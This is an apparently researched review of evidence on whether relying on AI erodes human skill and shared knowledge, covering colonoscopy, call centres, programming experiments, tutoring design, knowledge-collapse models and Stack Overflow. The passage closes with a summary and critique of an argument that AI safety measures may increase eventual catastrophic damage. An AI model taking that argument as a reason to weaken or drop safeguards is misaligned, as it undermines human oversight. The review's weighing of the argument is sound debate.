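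These figures make a large, lasting loss unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one. At the lower end of the confidence interval for the experienced group, the odds of detection are 24% lower than before, which would mean a detection rate of about 23%. AI also did not help these doctors while it was on, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small growths, a count limited to growths of at least 5 millimetres might not show the same problem.

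Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This fits a change in attention better than a loss of skill.

A Japanese study makes that reconciliation harder. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. As in Poland, doctors worked with and without it during the same period. Over three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates seem to have kept improving. The study included 53 endoscopists, nearly three times as many as in Poland, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). It was not randomised and covered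 a single hospital, and other improvements over the three years could have hidden a small loss. Even so, it counts against the idea that alternating between AI and unaided work regularly lowers detection by a fifth.

There is less evidence on beginners. The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Much of the apparent gain between the first and last phases was due to which doctors did the most examinations in the last phase, and it almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors. These doctors had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025)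 found better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study had only six endoscopists.

Together these studies show no lasting deskilling in colonoscopy. The Polish result may reflect a real lapse in attention, and it deserves a proper test, ideally one that randomly assigns when each doctor works with or without AI.

### Call-centre staff during outages

Call-centre workers are the clearest case of people keeping something they gained from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business software firm as it gradually introduced a chat assistant. The assistant suggested replies to customers, and agents could send, edit or ignore its suggestions. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced agents improved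 by about 30%. After two months in the job, agents with the assistant did as well as agents without it who had been there more than six months.

The assistant sometimes went down for technical reasons, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues test what agents could do alone. They found that during these outages agents were still more productive than before they got the assistant. The gains were largest among those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

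Part of this may be ordinary experience, since new agents get faster anyway. Experience alone does not easily explain why agents who followed the suggestions closely gained more, though they may also have been more eager to learn. The comparison is with the agents' own past performance, so it shows that they did not end up worse than they began, but not whether they learned as much as they would have from the same months of unaided work.

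Outages also tested these workers much less severely than the Air France emergency tested its crew. Staff who lose a chat assistant still face ordinary customer problems, whereas a pilot whose autopilot disconnects because its instruments have failed must also deal with that failure. Bainbridge's argument concerns handovers like the pilot's, and the call-centre result provides little evidence about those.

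The most skilled agents got little from the assistant. They worked slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. They still followed its suggestions increasingly often. The researchers also warn that later versions may be worse at new problems if the best agents contribute fewer solutions of their own for the AI to learn from.

### Teacher or substitute

One likely reason for the difference is how much the automation shows the worker. A suggested reply is a worked example. The call-centre agent reads it, decides whether to send it and sees how the customer responds, so the agent can later give the same explanation without help. An AI mark on a colonoscopy screen shows where a growth might be but not how to search for one. An autopilot that holds the wings level teaches the pilot even less, because it makes the correction without the pilot deciding anything.

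Skill also depends on whether people still make the effort themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes between AI that replaces practice and AI that supports it, and reviews experiments on both. In one, secondary-school students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% better grades on practice mathematics problems but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. An AI tutor that gave hints improved practice grades without that loss. This agrees with the finding that people learn more when they attempt a question before seeing the answer. Chess players who trained with computers also improved, by roughly 11 rating points a year. The computer replaced the opponent, so the player still had to choose every move.

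Call-centre agents could send suggestions without thinking, though, and they still learned. They may have learned because they had a lot to learn and their tasks recurred. Starting skill does not reliably predict the outcome either. In an experiment with patent lawyers that Yao describes, senior lawyers who had used AI for three months did better than a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly, perhaps because the AI had taught some and done the work for others.

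Incentives probably matter too. In Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor describe a model in which workers stop checking an AI that is usually right, because checking takes effort and someone else bears most of the consequences of an error. Their skills then fade, and they fade faster in complex work. The model has not been tested on the groups in this section, and its assumption about who bears the consequences doesn't fit pilots, who share those of a crash.

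Where people may have to take over from the AI, van de Sande and colleagues propose switching it off for regular periods and keeping separate records of performance with and without it. Researchers at the Tuck School of Business also advise testing whether staff can still spot the AI's errors. This test may be the more useful measure if other workers resemble the pilots in the 747 simulator, who could still fly the aircraft but were worse at noticing that an instrument had failed.

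## Learning to program with an AI assistant

Programmers who learned a new tool with an AI assistant understood it less well afterwards than programmers who learned it without one. They also encountered fewer errors, so this is the most direct evidence so far on whether people learn less when an AI absorbs their errors. But no experiment has yet varied the errors alone, and several studies suggest that learning depends mainly on how much of the thinking the learner still does.

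### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used the programming language Python at least once a week. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write a full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how Trio works, what a piece of code does and what is wrong with a faulty one.

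The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the study. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 4 to 27 percentage points, so AI very likely reduced learning in this study, but it is uncertain by how much. The gap was larger in an earlier pilot with 20 people.

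The assistant saved little time. People who used it finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and some spent up to 11 minutes asking it questions. Everyone with AI finished the second task, while four people without it ran out of time, but the group without AI still learned more.

### Did the missing errors matter?

Participants with AI encountered a median of one error, compared with three for those without it. Of the 12 people who encountered no errors, ten had the assistant. Many of the errors were typing mistakes, but some came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, Python prints a warning if a programmer calls a certain kind of function without the keyword that makes it run. Working out what the warning means teaches a rule that was on the quiz, and the group without AI had far more errors of this sort.

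Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members met these errors and solved them alone. The quiz results give this some support, since the gap between the groups was largest on debugging (finding and explaining faults) and smallest on reading code, which both groups had done plenty of. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, and there are other possible explanations. Besides meeting fewer errors, people who used the assistant spent less time writing code, and one admitted to getting "lazy" and reading the introduction to Trio less closely. The experiment randomised access to AI, not the number of errors, so it cannot separate these explanations. A better test would give two groups the same assistant and have it repair errors for one group but only report them to the other.

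How people used the assistant offers another clue. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
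| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The results for the seven people who asked only about concepts fit the error hypothesis well. They ran into many errors, solved them without help and scored about as high as people who had no AI. The four who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code scored lowest, which suggests that people learn little from errors they don't solve themselves.

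The scores of the five people in the top two rows are harder to explain. The AI wrote their code, yet they averaged about 75%, more than the group without AI. If that isn't luck, people can learn from a good explanation what they would have learned from an error, and AI can absorb errors without reducing learning as long as people ask what it did and why.

The difference in scores could easily be luck, though, because the groups had only two and three people. People also chose how to work, and someone who is struggling will ask for more fixes and probably score badly anyway. Anthropic accepts that these patterns do not show what caused the scores.

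### A short lesson and a narrow quiz

*The truth about AI and skill retention* (Engineer's Codex) objects that the quiz favoured the group without AI, because it tested what that group had practised and left out writing code. Shen and Tamkin excluded code writing so that syntax errors would not distort the scores. The objection would be serious if the aim were to measure who could produce working code with AI, but it matters less for measuring who could check the AI's work, since that requires reading and debugging.

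Engineer's Codex makes a stronger point about time. Shen and Tamkin tested people right after a half-hour exercise, whereas programmers build their skills over months. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, waited slightly longer before testing. They had 55 computer science students solve three problems in C with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search.

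| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The gap in recall was still there two days later. But some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which people remember better if they wrote them. Forgetting those details is much less serious than being unable to program. Bergh and Vassar also describe an earlier experiment in which AI helped beginners write Python and did not significantly affect what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

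Some evidence of longer-lasting losses comes from outside these programming experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a study of 120 people in which those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

One careful experiment found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were free to use AI then scored 63.5% on a test without it, compared with 56.3% for those who were not. A week later the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%. Most of the AI users had asked it to explain things. The few who had it write the essay for them seemed to lose their gains within the week.

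Two differences from the Trio experiment may account for this. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, whereas Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. Essays also produce no error messages, so a student who misunderstands gene editing can write a fluent page about it and never find out. The AI therefore had plenty of misunderstandings to correct and took away few errors that students would have learned from. Programming may be unusual in how quickly and clearly it reveals mistakes.

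In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Goedecke makes a different objection. Goedecke agrees that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but points out that they may also complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. In the Trio experiment, AI users scored about 75% as high on the quiz as people who worked without AI, but they were only fast enough to do about a tenth more tasks in the same time.

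Newer tools would save much more time than that. Many of the AI users spent their time retyping GPT-4o's code by hand, and a current AI agent would insert the code itself. The programmer would probably also learn less from each task, as Shen and Tamkin expect. The break-even point would therefore move, and nobody has measured where it is now.

### Failed attempts on Codeforces

Yao looked for a similar effect over years of practice by following 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on set problems and enter contests that give them a rating, as in chess. When a user submits a program, the site reports whether it works, so every failed attempt is on record.

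The site does not record who used AI, so Yao inferred it from whether people solved more problems on the first try, needed fewer attempts per problem and made fewer quick retries after a failure. After ChatGPT came out, users who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, which is about 6% of the average gain of 300. The difference is small but could build up over a career.

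This held for users who had not reached the finals of either of two international competitions that ban AI, one for university teams and one for school students. Among finalists, the pattern had no clear link with rating growth. Among university finalists who had started after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had moved further towards the pattern were on teams that scored slightly higher. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it to practise harder.

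Yao had to infer AI use, but that is less of a problem than usual for the question of small failures, because failed attempts were recorded directly. Users who failed less often improved more slowly, whatever the reason they failed less. This link was weak among users who started competing before 2019 and strongest among those who started after the first widely used AI coding tool came out in 2021, which points towards AI. People who practise on problems that are too easy also fail rarely and improve slowly, but if that were the whole explanation, the link should have existed before AI too.

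Other details are evidence against it. Practice habits did not change sharply when the AI tools came out, and the shift was largest on fairly hard problems, where the AI of the time was least reliable. Nobody supervises Codeforces contests, so the ratings may partly reflect help from AI. The contrast with the finalists also depends on which users count as active. When Yao used a looser rule, the pattern was associated with slower growth among finalists as well.

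### Putting a price on help

Researchers can control the amount of help more closely in a laboratory than on a website. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles in which they put six objects in order using five clues. They first worked alone, then had a 20-minute period when some of them could ask a simulated AI for help, and then worked alone again. Each time someone asked, the AI revealed the correct place of one object.

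Wu and colleagues randomly varied the penalty for asking the AI for help. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point. A third group had no AI. People with the smaller penalty asked for help about twice as often as people with the larger one.

| Help during the middle phase | Gain in correct placements per minute, working alone |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 |
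| Expensive | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 1.32 |

Everyone improved, but the group with cheap help improved by about a third less than the group with none. The groups' order is what one would expect if help displaces learning, but the statistical support is weak, since a difference that large between those two groups would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. In the final phase the groups were equally accurate, but those given cheap help were slower, taking 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92.

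People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. Each extra minute of independent work, out of the 20 minutes, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. People who are keen to learn may also be slower to ask, so this does not show that waiting helps, though it is consistent with the earlier finding that people learn more if they try a question before they see the answer.

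### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test of whether a different design can prevent the loss. Nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics in classes randomly assigned to use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutoring version of it, or only books and notes. After each session, pupils took an exam without any help, on problems very like those they had just practised. The ordinary chatbot lowered exam grades by 17%.

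| Practised with | Practice grade | Exam grade |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The 17% is relative to a low mark, so it amounts to about five percentage points. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Learners who can't tell that they are learning less are unlikely to correct the problem themselves.

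*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions that Bastani and colleagues gave the tutor. They told it to ask what the pupil had done so far before offering any help. If a step was wrong, the tutor was to point out and explain the mistake, then give as small a hint as possible and never the full solution, so that the pupil still had to correct the work.

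Pupils with the ordinary chatbot mostly just asked for the answer, and they seem to have copied it without following the method, whether or not the method was right. The chatbot was correct only 51% of the time, but its faulty reasoning on a practice problem did no detectable extra harm on the matching exam problem. Wrong methods learned from the chatbot therefore don't seem to explain why these pupils did badly in the exam.

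Teachers had also given the tutor correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, so hints were only part of the difference the experiment tested. Pupils with the tutor more than doubled their practice grades but did no better in the exam than pupils who had books and notes and no AI. This is good evidence that AI help need not reduce learning, but it is not evidence that hints increase it.

A coding assistant could follow the same approach. It might tell a programmer that the program fails on an empty list, or mark the faulty line, but withhold the fix until the programmer had tried to write one. The assistant would still catch the error before it reached a customer, but the programmer would have to find the cause.

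How much help an assistant should hold back depends on the learner. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) covers 215 students on a first programming course. Hints in plain language were associated with faster progress to a correct program. Showing students an example on which their program failed helped little, even when the example was valid, probably because beginners did not know how to work back from it to the bug. The study measured how soon students got the exercise right, so the harder kind of feedback might still have taught them more, but an error is not much use to a learner who cannot solve it. Fan describes a trial with 329 students in which direct advice led to revisions much more often than questions meant to make students reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best.

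Learners can also bypass the hints. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. The main AI companies already offer learning modes that explain more and do less of the work, but a programmer with a deadline has little reason to turn one on when the ordinary assistant is just as easy to use. Hints are most likely to work where a teacher or employer sets aside time for learning and later tests people without AI.

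### Skills for checking what AI writes

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the ability to write code by hand matters less than it did when these programmers trained. Shen and Tamkin expected this change, which is another reason they did not test that ability. The people responsible for the code still need to read it, understand its design and recognise when something is wrong. In the Trio experiment, AI users fell furthest behind on debugging, which is close to that last skill.

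AI is also getting better at debugging. If it catches nearly all of its own mistakes, most programmers could manage without knowing how to debug, just as most drivers manage without knowing how to repair an engine. But the faults it misses would tend to be the difficult ones, for the same reason that fires that escape suppression are disproportionately severe, and somebody would have to fix them without having practised on easy ones.

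Instead of training every programmer, a company could train a smaller number of specialists on old bugs, much as airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. Goedecke suggests that engineers may have to spend perhaps 20% of their time studying the code they are responsible for, because they will no longer learn it by writing it. This would use up some of the time that AI saves employers, and it is not yet clear that studying finished code teaches people to debug as effectively as fixing their own mistakes does.

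## Models of a society that relies on accurate AI

People also learn from other people's mistakes. A programmer who traces a strange bug and posts the answer online saves others from having to solve it, and a hospital that records its errors can change its procedures. AI that absorbs errors could reduce these shared benefits even if nobody's own skills got worse. This argument rests mostly on theory, with little direct evidence about institutions. Two models from 2026 show how reliance on accurate AI could deplete a society's knowledge or skill, but their most alarming results depend on quantities that the researchers had to assume.

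### How accurate advice could reduce shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Their argument has five steps:

1. People make an effort to learn mainly because it helps with their own case.
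2. The same effort adds a little to general knowledge, as when an engineer fixes a rare fault and writes up the solution. Almost all of that benefit goes to other people, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work.
3. AI gives accurate advice about the particular case, which makes effort less worthwhile.
4. With less effort, people add less to general knowledge. Meanwhile the old knowledge goes out of date, because new diseases and new software keep appearing.
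5. Facts about a case are less useful to someone with little general knowledge, so as the shared stock shrinks, people make even less effort.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | Stock of general knowledge, measured as the precision of what everyone knows |
| e | Effort each person makes to learn |
| I | Number of people whose contributions are pooled |
| λ | How much a unit of effort adds to general knowledge |
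| Σ² | How much the world changes between one period and the next |
| τ | Accuracy of the AI's advice about a particular case |

The key equation gives the next period's stock:

X(next) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λIe)]

Effort adds λIe to the stock, and change in the world then removes some of it. The AI's accuracy, τ, does not appear in the equation. It affects the stock only because people choose a lower e when τ is higher.

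### Why welfare rises and then falls

In the simplest version of the model, a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both the general facts and the particular case. The table shows the solution for one set of invented values (λI = 10, Σ² = 0.1, and effort e that lowers a person's payoff by e²/2 and adds e to the precision of what they know about their own case). An AI accuracy of 1 means the advice is as informative as what people know about their own case without any effort.

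| AI accuracy | Effort, compared with no AI | Right about general facts | Right about own case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| 1 | 46% | 89% | 85% | 76% |
| 2 | 22% | 82% | 92% | 76% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 58% | 99% | 58% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 26% | 99.9% | 26% |

The first improvements in AI help a lot, because people were often wrong about their own case and general knowledge was plentiful. Later improvements have little left to correct. Raising the AI's accuracy from 2 to 5 makes people right about their own case 7 percentage points more often, but right about the general facts 24 points less often. Welfare in the model also subtracts people's effort, but this is too small here to change the pattern. In the bottom row, nobody could do better by refusing the AI's advice, because the harm comes from what earlier people stopped contributing.

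General knowledge shrinks smoothly in this example. It would collapse suddenly only if effort responded much more strongly to its reward, with an elasticity above 4. A 1% fall in the reward would then cut effort by more than 4%. At an elasticity of exactly 4, halving the reward would cut effort by about 94%.

The number 4 comes from the case where very little general knowledge is left. If the stock halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter of the effort. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls by half, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero. In that case there is a tipping point, and a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and above a certain accuracy general knowledge disappears however much the society started with.

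### Sharing more or limiting accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues find that pooling human knowledge more widely always raises welfare in their model. Pooling makes each person's effort go further, and the larger stock of knowledge then encourages more effort. But when pooling is extensive, the AI accuracy a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge. Each further equal gain in accuracy would require multiplying that number again, which cannot continue for long in a finite population.

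Their other remedy is to limit the AI's accuracy by adding noise to its advice. If general knowledge has already fallen too low, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely, which a summary by the MIT Stone Center describes as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI. Once people had rebuilt that knowledge, the regulator would allow AI again with a permanent cap on its accuracy.

Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so welfare lost during a moratorium of any finite length does not count against the policy. The moratorium also works only if general knowledge is still above the tipping point that would exist without AI. Where collapse is possible and pooling is very extensive, the formulas put the best cap at more than 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse, so a regulator who overestimated that threshold by a quarter could set the cap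 above it.

A cap would also be hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) that no developer wants to make its product worse, and that accuracy has too many dimensions for countries to specify and verify easily. They think limits within particular professions are more realistic, but they prefer better sharing of human knowledge. Their preference seems right, since sharing would help even if the theory of collapse turned out to be wrong.

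### Experts, teachers and AI that makes discoveries

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, everyone responds to AI in the same way. Kallel and El Louadi object that doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, so they may keep learning when the immediate reward falls. The elasticity, meaning how strongly learning effort responds to its reward, probably varies widely between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure it, and without that measurement nobody can say which fields, if any, could collapse.

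People in the model also live for only one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this leaves out older experts who teach and preserve what they know. AI advice doesn't remove their reason to work, so some general knowledge would survive even if beginners stopped contributing. This is a good objection to the claim that knowledge would fall to zero, but a weaker one to the claim that it would decline a lot, because today's older experts learned by doing the work themselves, as Bainbridge's first generation of plant supervisors did.

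The most important objection is that AI can add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. They say the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension for fields where a computer can check the answer, such as formal proofs. In that version, general knowledge never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it.

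But the extension holds the AI's discoveries constant while its advice improves, even though the same advances in AI could increase both. Leaving out this possibility is a serious omission, given AI's many new results in mathematics in 2026. In the invented example above, if AI added at least about 5% as much general knowledge as people used to, everyone would end up at least as well off as without AI, however accurate its advice became. The percentage depends on the values chosen, but the example shows how sensitive the pessimistic result is to a small contribution from AI.

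Mathematics is the most favourable case, because a computer can check a proof. New ideas about how to run a hospital or raise a child are much harder to check, so AI might depend on human experience for longer in those areas. A correct proof is also less useful to people if nobody understands it well enough to apply it.

### Outages as forced practice

The "enrichment paradox" model by Park and colleagues concerns individual skill instead of shared knowledge. It follows human capability, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D, both between 0 and 1:

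dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign is learning, which happens only on the tasks that people still do themselves. The rest is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β are the rates of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small number that lets people relearn slowly from nothing. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate.

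When the AI is 90% as capable as an expert and always available, human capability settles at 0.127. When the AI is unavailable 25% of the time, capability settles at 0.346, 2.7 times as high. The improvement comes from the assumption that nobody delegates during an outage, so everybody practises every task and forgets nothing. An outage restores skill much as a flood restores awareness in the flood-memory equation.

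Outages help in this model only because they force people to practise, and planned practice works about as well. In simulations where outages took up 5% of the time, reserving another 20% of tasks for people raised capability from 0.159 to 0.305, and reserving 30% raised it to 0.418. An employer could get most of the benefit by scheduling work without AI. The result doesn't support the idea that people learn from small failures, because nobody in the model makes a mistake or learns from one.

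The model also measures only skill, not the harm outages do. If a hospital's AI failed one day in four, its doctors would get more practice, but its patients could be worse off.

The numbers are not a forecast. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate in each field to a single result. For colonoscopy, they used the fall in detection at the Polish clinics, but the cause of that fall is uncertain. For aviation, they used a test that 38% of pilots failed, and treated this as a 38% loss of ability. The model also closely fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but they took internet use as a proxy for delegation, and much else changed in those schools over the two decades.

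With outages 20% of the time, capability rose by a factor of 1.2 to 11, depending on the assumed forgetting rate and the range of tasks that AI can do. The paper gives inconsistent results for rarer outages. With outages 5% of the time, capability is 0.16 in the main text and about 0.35 in the supplement. Park and colleagues describe their central prediction, an abrupt collapse once AI is about 85% as capable as an expert, as a hypothesis.

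### What happens to the record of mistakes

People notice an outage, but they can't notice an error that is corrected silently. This matters in another model, by Collins and colleagues. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes the model, which starts from Rogers' paradox: easy copying leaves a population no better off on average, because people keep copying until it benefits them no more than learning for themselves. Copying from AI has the same result, but people escape the paradox if they relearn something for themselves after a copied answer fails, which they can do only if they find out that it failed.

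Suppose an accounts department makes 100 mistakes a month, and its staff notice and log 30 of them. An AI then silently corrects 90% of the mistakes, and the staff log 30% of the rest, which is three. If a badly designed form later doubles the number of mistakes to 200, the number logged rises only from three to six. Without the AI, it would have risen from 30 to 60, and a manager would probably have investigated. Customers are still much better off, since only 20 mistakes reach them instead of 200. But the fault in the form will last longer, and the staff will have less warning of it if the AI stops working.

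If the AI recorded its repairs, the log would contain 93 of the original 100 mistakes, three times as many as the staff noticed. AI could therefore give an institution a much better record of its mistakes, though somebody would still have to act on it.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose that safety reviews examine whether an AI system improves or weakens an institution's ability to correct its errors. They suggest measures such as the number of near misses that staff report, how long it takes to find errors, and the share of seriously wrong outputs that someone corrects before they lead to further action. The article contains no new data on whether AI has weakened institutions' ability to correct errors.

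Some of these measures could mislead. Reports of near misses may fall because there are fewer near misses or because people have stopped noticing them. Silent repair could even raise the share of errors corrected in time while the staff learn nothing about the cause. Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is more useful because the institution knows how many errors it planted, so it can rule out a drop in errors as the reason reviewers catch fewer.

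Output alone would not reveal the problem. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that AI can keep a company's work looking normal while the company loses peer review and the people who remember why its systems work as they do. The paper is also conceptual, but its argument is a good reason to test what staff can find and explain.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Public question sites provide some field evidence on shared knowledge. On Stack Overflow, programmers post problems they cannot solve and others answer in public, so the site is partly a searchable record of small failures. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was limited. This comparison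 makes a general decline in such sites a less likely explanation.

Basic questions declined fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to classify a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the sample before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The decline in basic questions was mainly in topics that the site already covered thoroughly, where one more answer would have added little, so it is less worrying than the fall in the total number of questions suggests.

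These are shares, however, so the number of advanced questions could still have fallen. It would have if the total number of questions dropped by more than 72%. A drop that large is possible. On a smaller site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell by 90%, from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The typical wait for a first answer there rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours.

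Some of this decline came before ChatGPT, which was released near the end of 2022. On the Ethereum site, the most highly rated users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022. Interest in Ethereum may also have changed.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared activity on Stack Overflow in the years before and after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly asked questions posted fewer questions but more answers. Their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. The questions these experienced users asked were also more often about new topics. They therefore seem to have kept contributing where public knowledge was most limited, though less often.

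These findings support one step in Acemoglu and colleagues' argument, that people contribute less in public when AI can help them privately, but they do not show that general knowledge has shrunk. Kallel and El Louadi point out that, under the model, AI's advice should also eventually get worse in fields where public knowledge has declined. So far AI coding tools have kept improving while the question sites shrank, perhaps because the tools can run a program and check whether it works. A few years may also be too short for the loss to show.

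Programmers may simply have moved their questions to private chats with AI. AI companies would then still have a record of what programmers get wrong, but other programmers could not search it.

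## The argument that AI safety measures raise the eventual damage

Developers use safety measures to prevent serious failures in AI systems. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that these measures may do more harm than good, because a system that would have failed early, when it could do only limited damage, instead fails later, when it is powerful enough to do far more. The conclusion follows from the premises, but one premise is that failure is certain, which is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

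### The doomed climber

The three philosophers start with a rock climber who is sure to fall. Four feet up, the climber asks for chalk for a better grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let the climber get higher first, so a fall that would have broken a few bones may be fatal. Anyone who knew this should refuse to hand over the chalk. The argument about AI has the same four premises.

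| Premise | Climber | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | The climber will fall | A safety failure will occur |
| Getting worse | A first fall from higher up does more harm on average | A first failure by a more powerful system does more harm on average |
| Comparison | Chalk raises the average height of the first fall | Safety measures raise the average power of AI at the first failure |
| Common decency | Don't do what you expect to make things worse | The same |

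Failure here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Cappelen and colleagues exempt most everyday safety measures, because sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help scalpels become more dangerous.

A levee similarly makes each damaging flood do more damage, but it also makes such floods rarer, which can leave the town better off overall. Chalk doesn't make the climber less likely to fall, so no benefit offsets the extra height.

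### When failure is less than certain

Suppose that without safety measures an AI system is certain to fail, at a cost of 10. With them, a failure would cost 100 but has only probability p. The expected loss with safety measures is 100p, so they make things worse only if

100p > 10, or p > 10%

Safety measures halve the expected loss if p is 5% but multiply it by five if p is 50%. The levee on the $100m plain had the same break-even point because it made floods ten times rarer.

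The break-even point falls as the possible damage grows. If a late failure caused damage of 10,000, p would have to be below 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the damage AI could do may have no upper limit, in which case no fixed p would be low enough.

Measures that only delay failure leave the probability of eventual failure at 100%. A constant 1% chance of failure each year adds up to more than 10% by the eleventh year and 63% within a century. But if the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every five years, the total never exceeds about 7.5%. Safety measures can therefore prevent failure, rather than only delay it, without being perfect, but the yearly risk has to keep falling, and faster than the possible damage rises.

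### Can safety improve fast enough?

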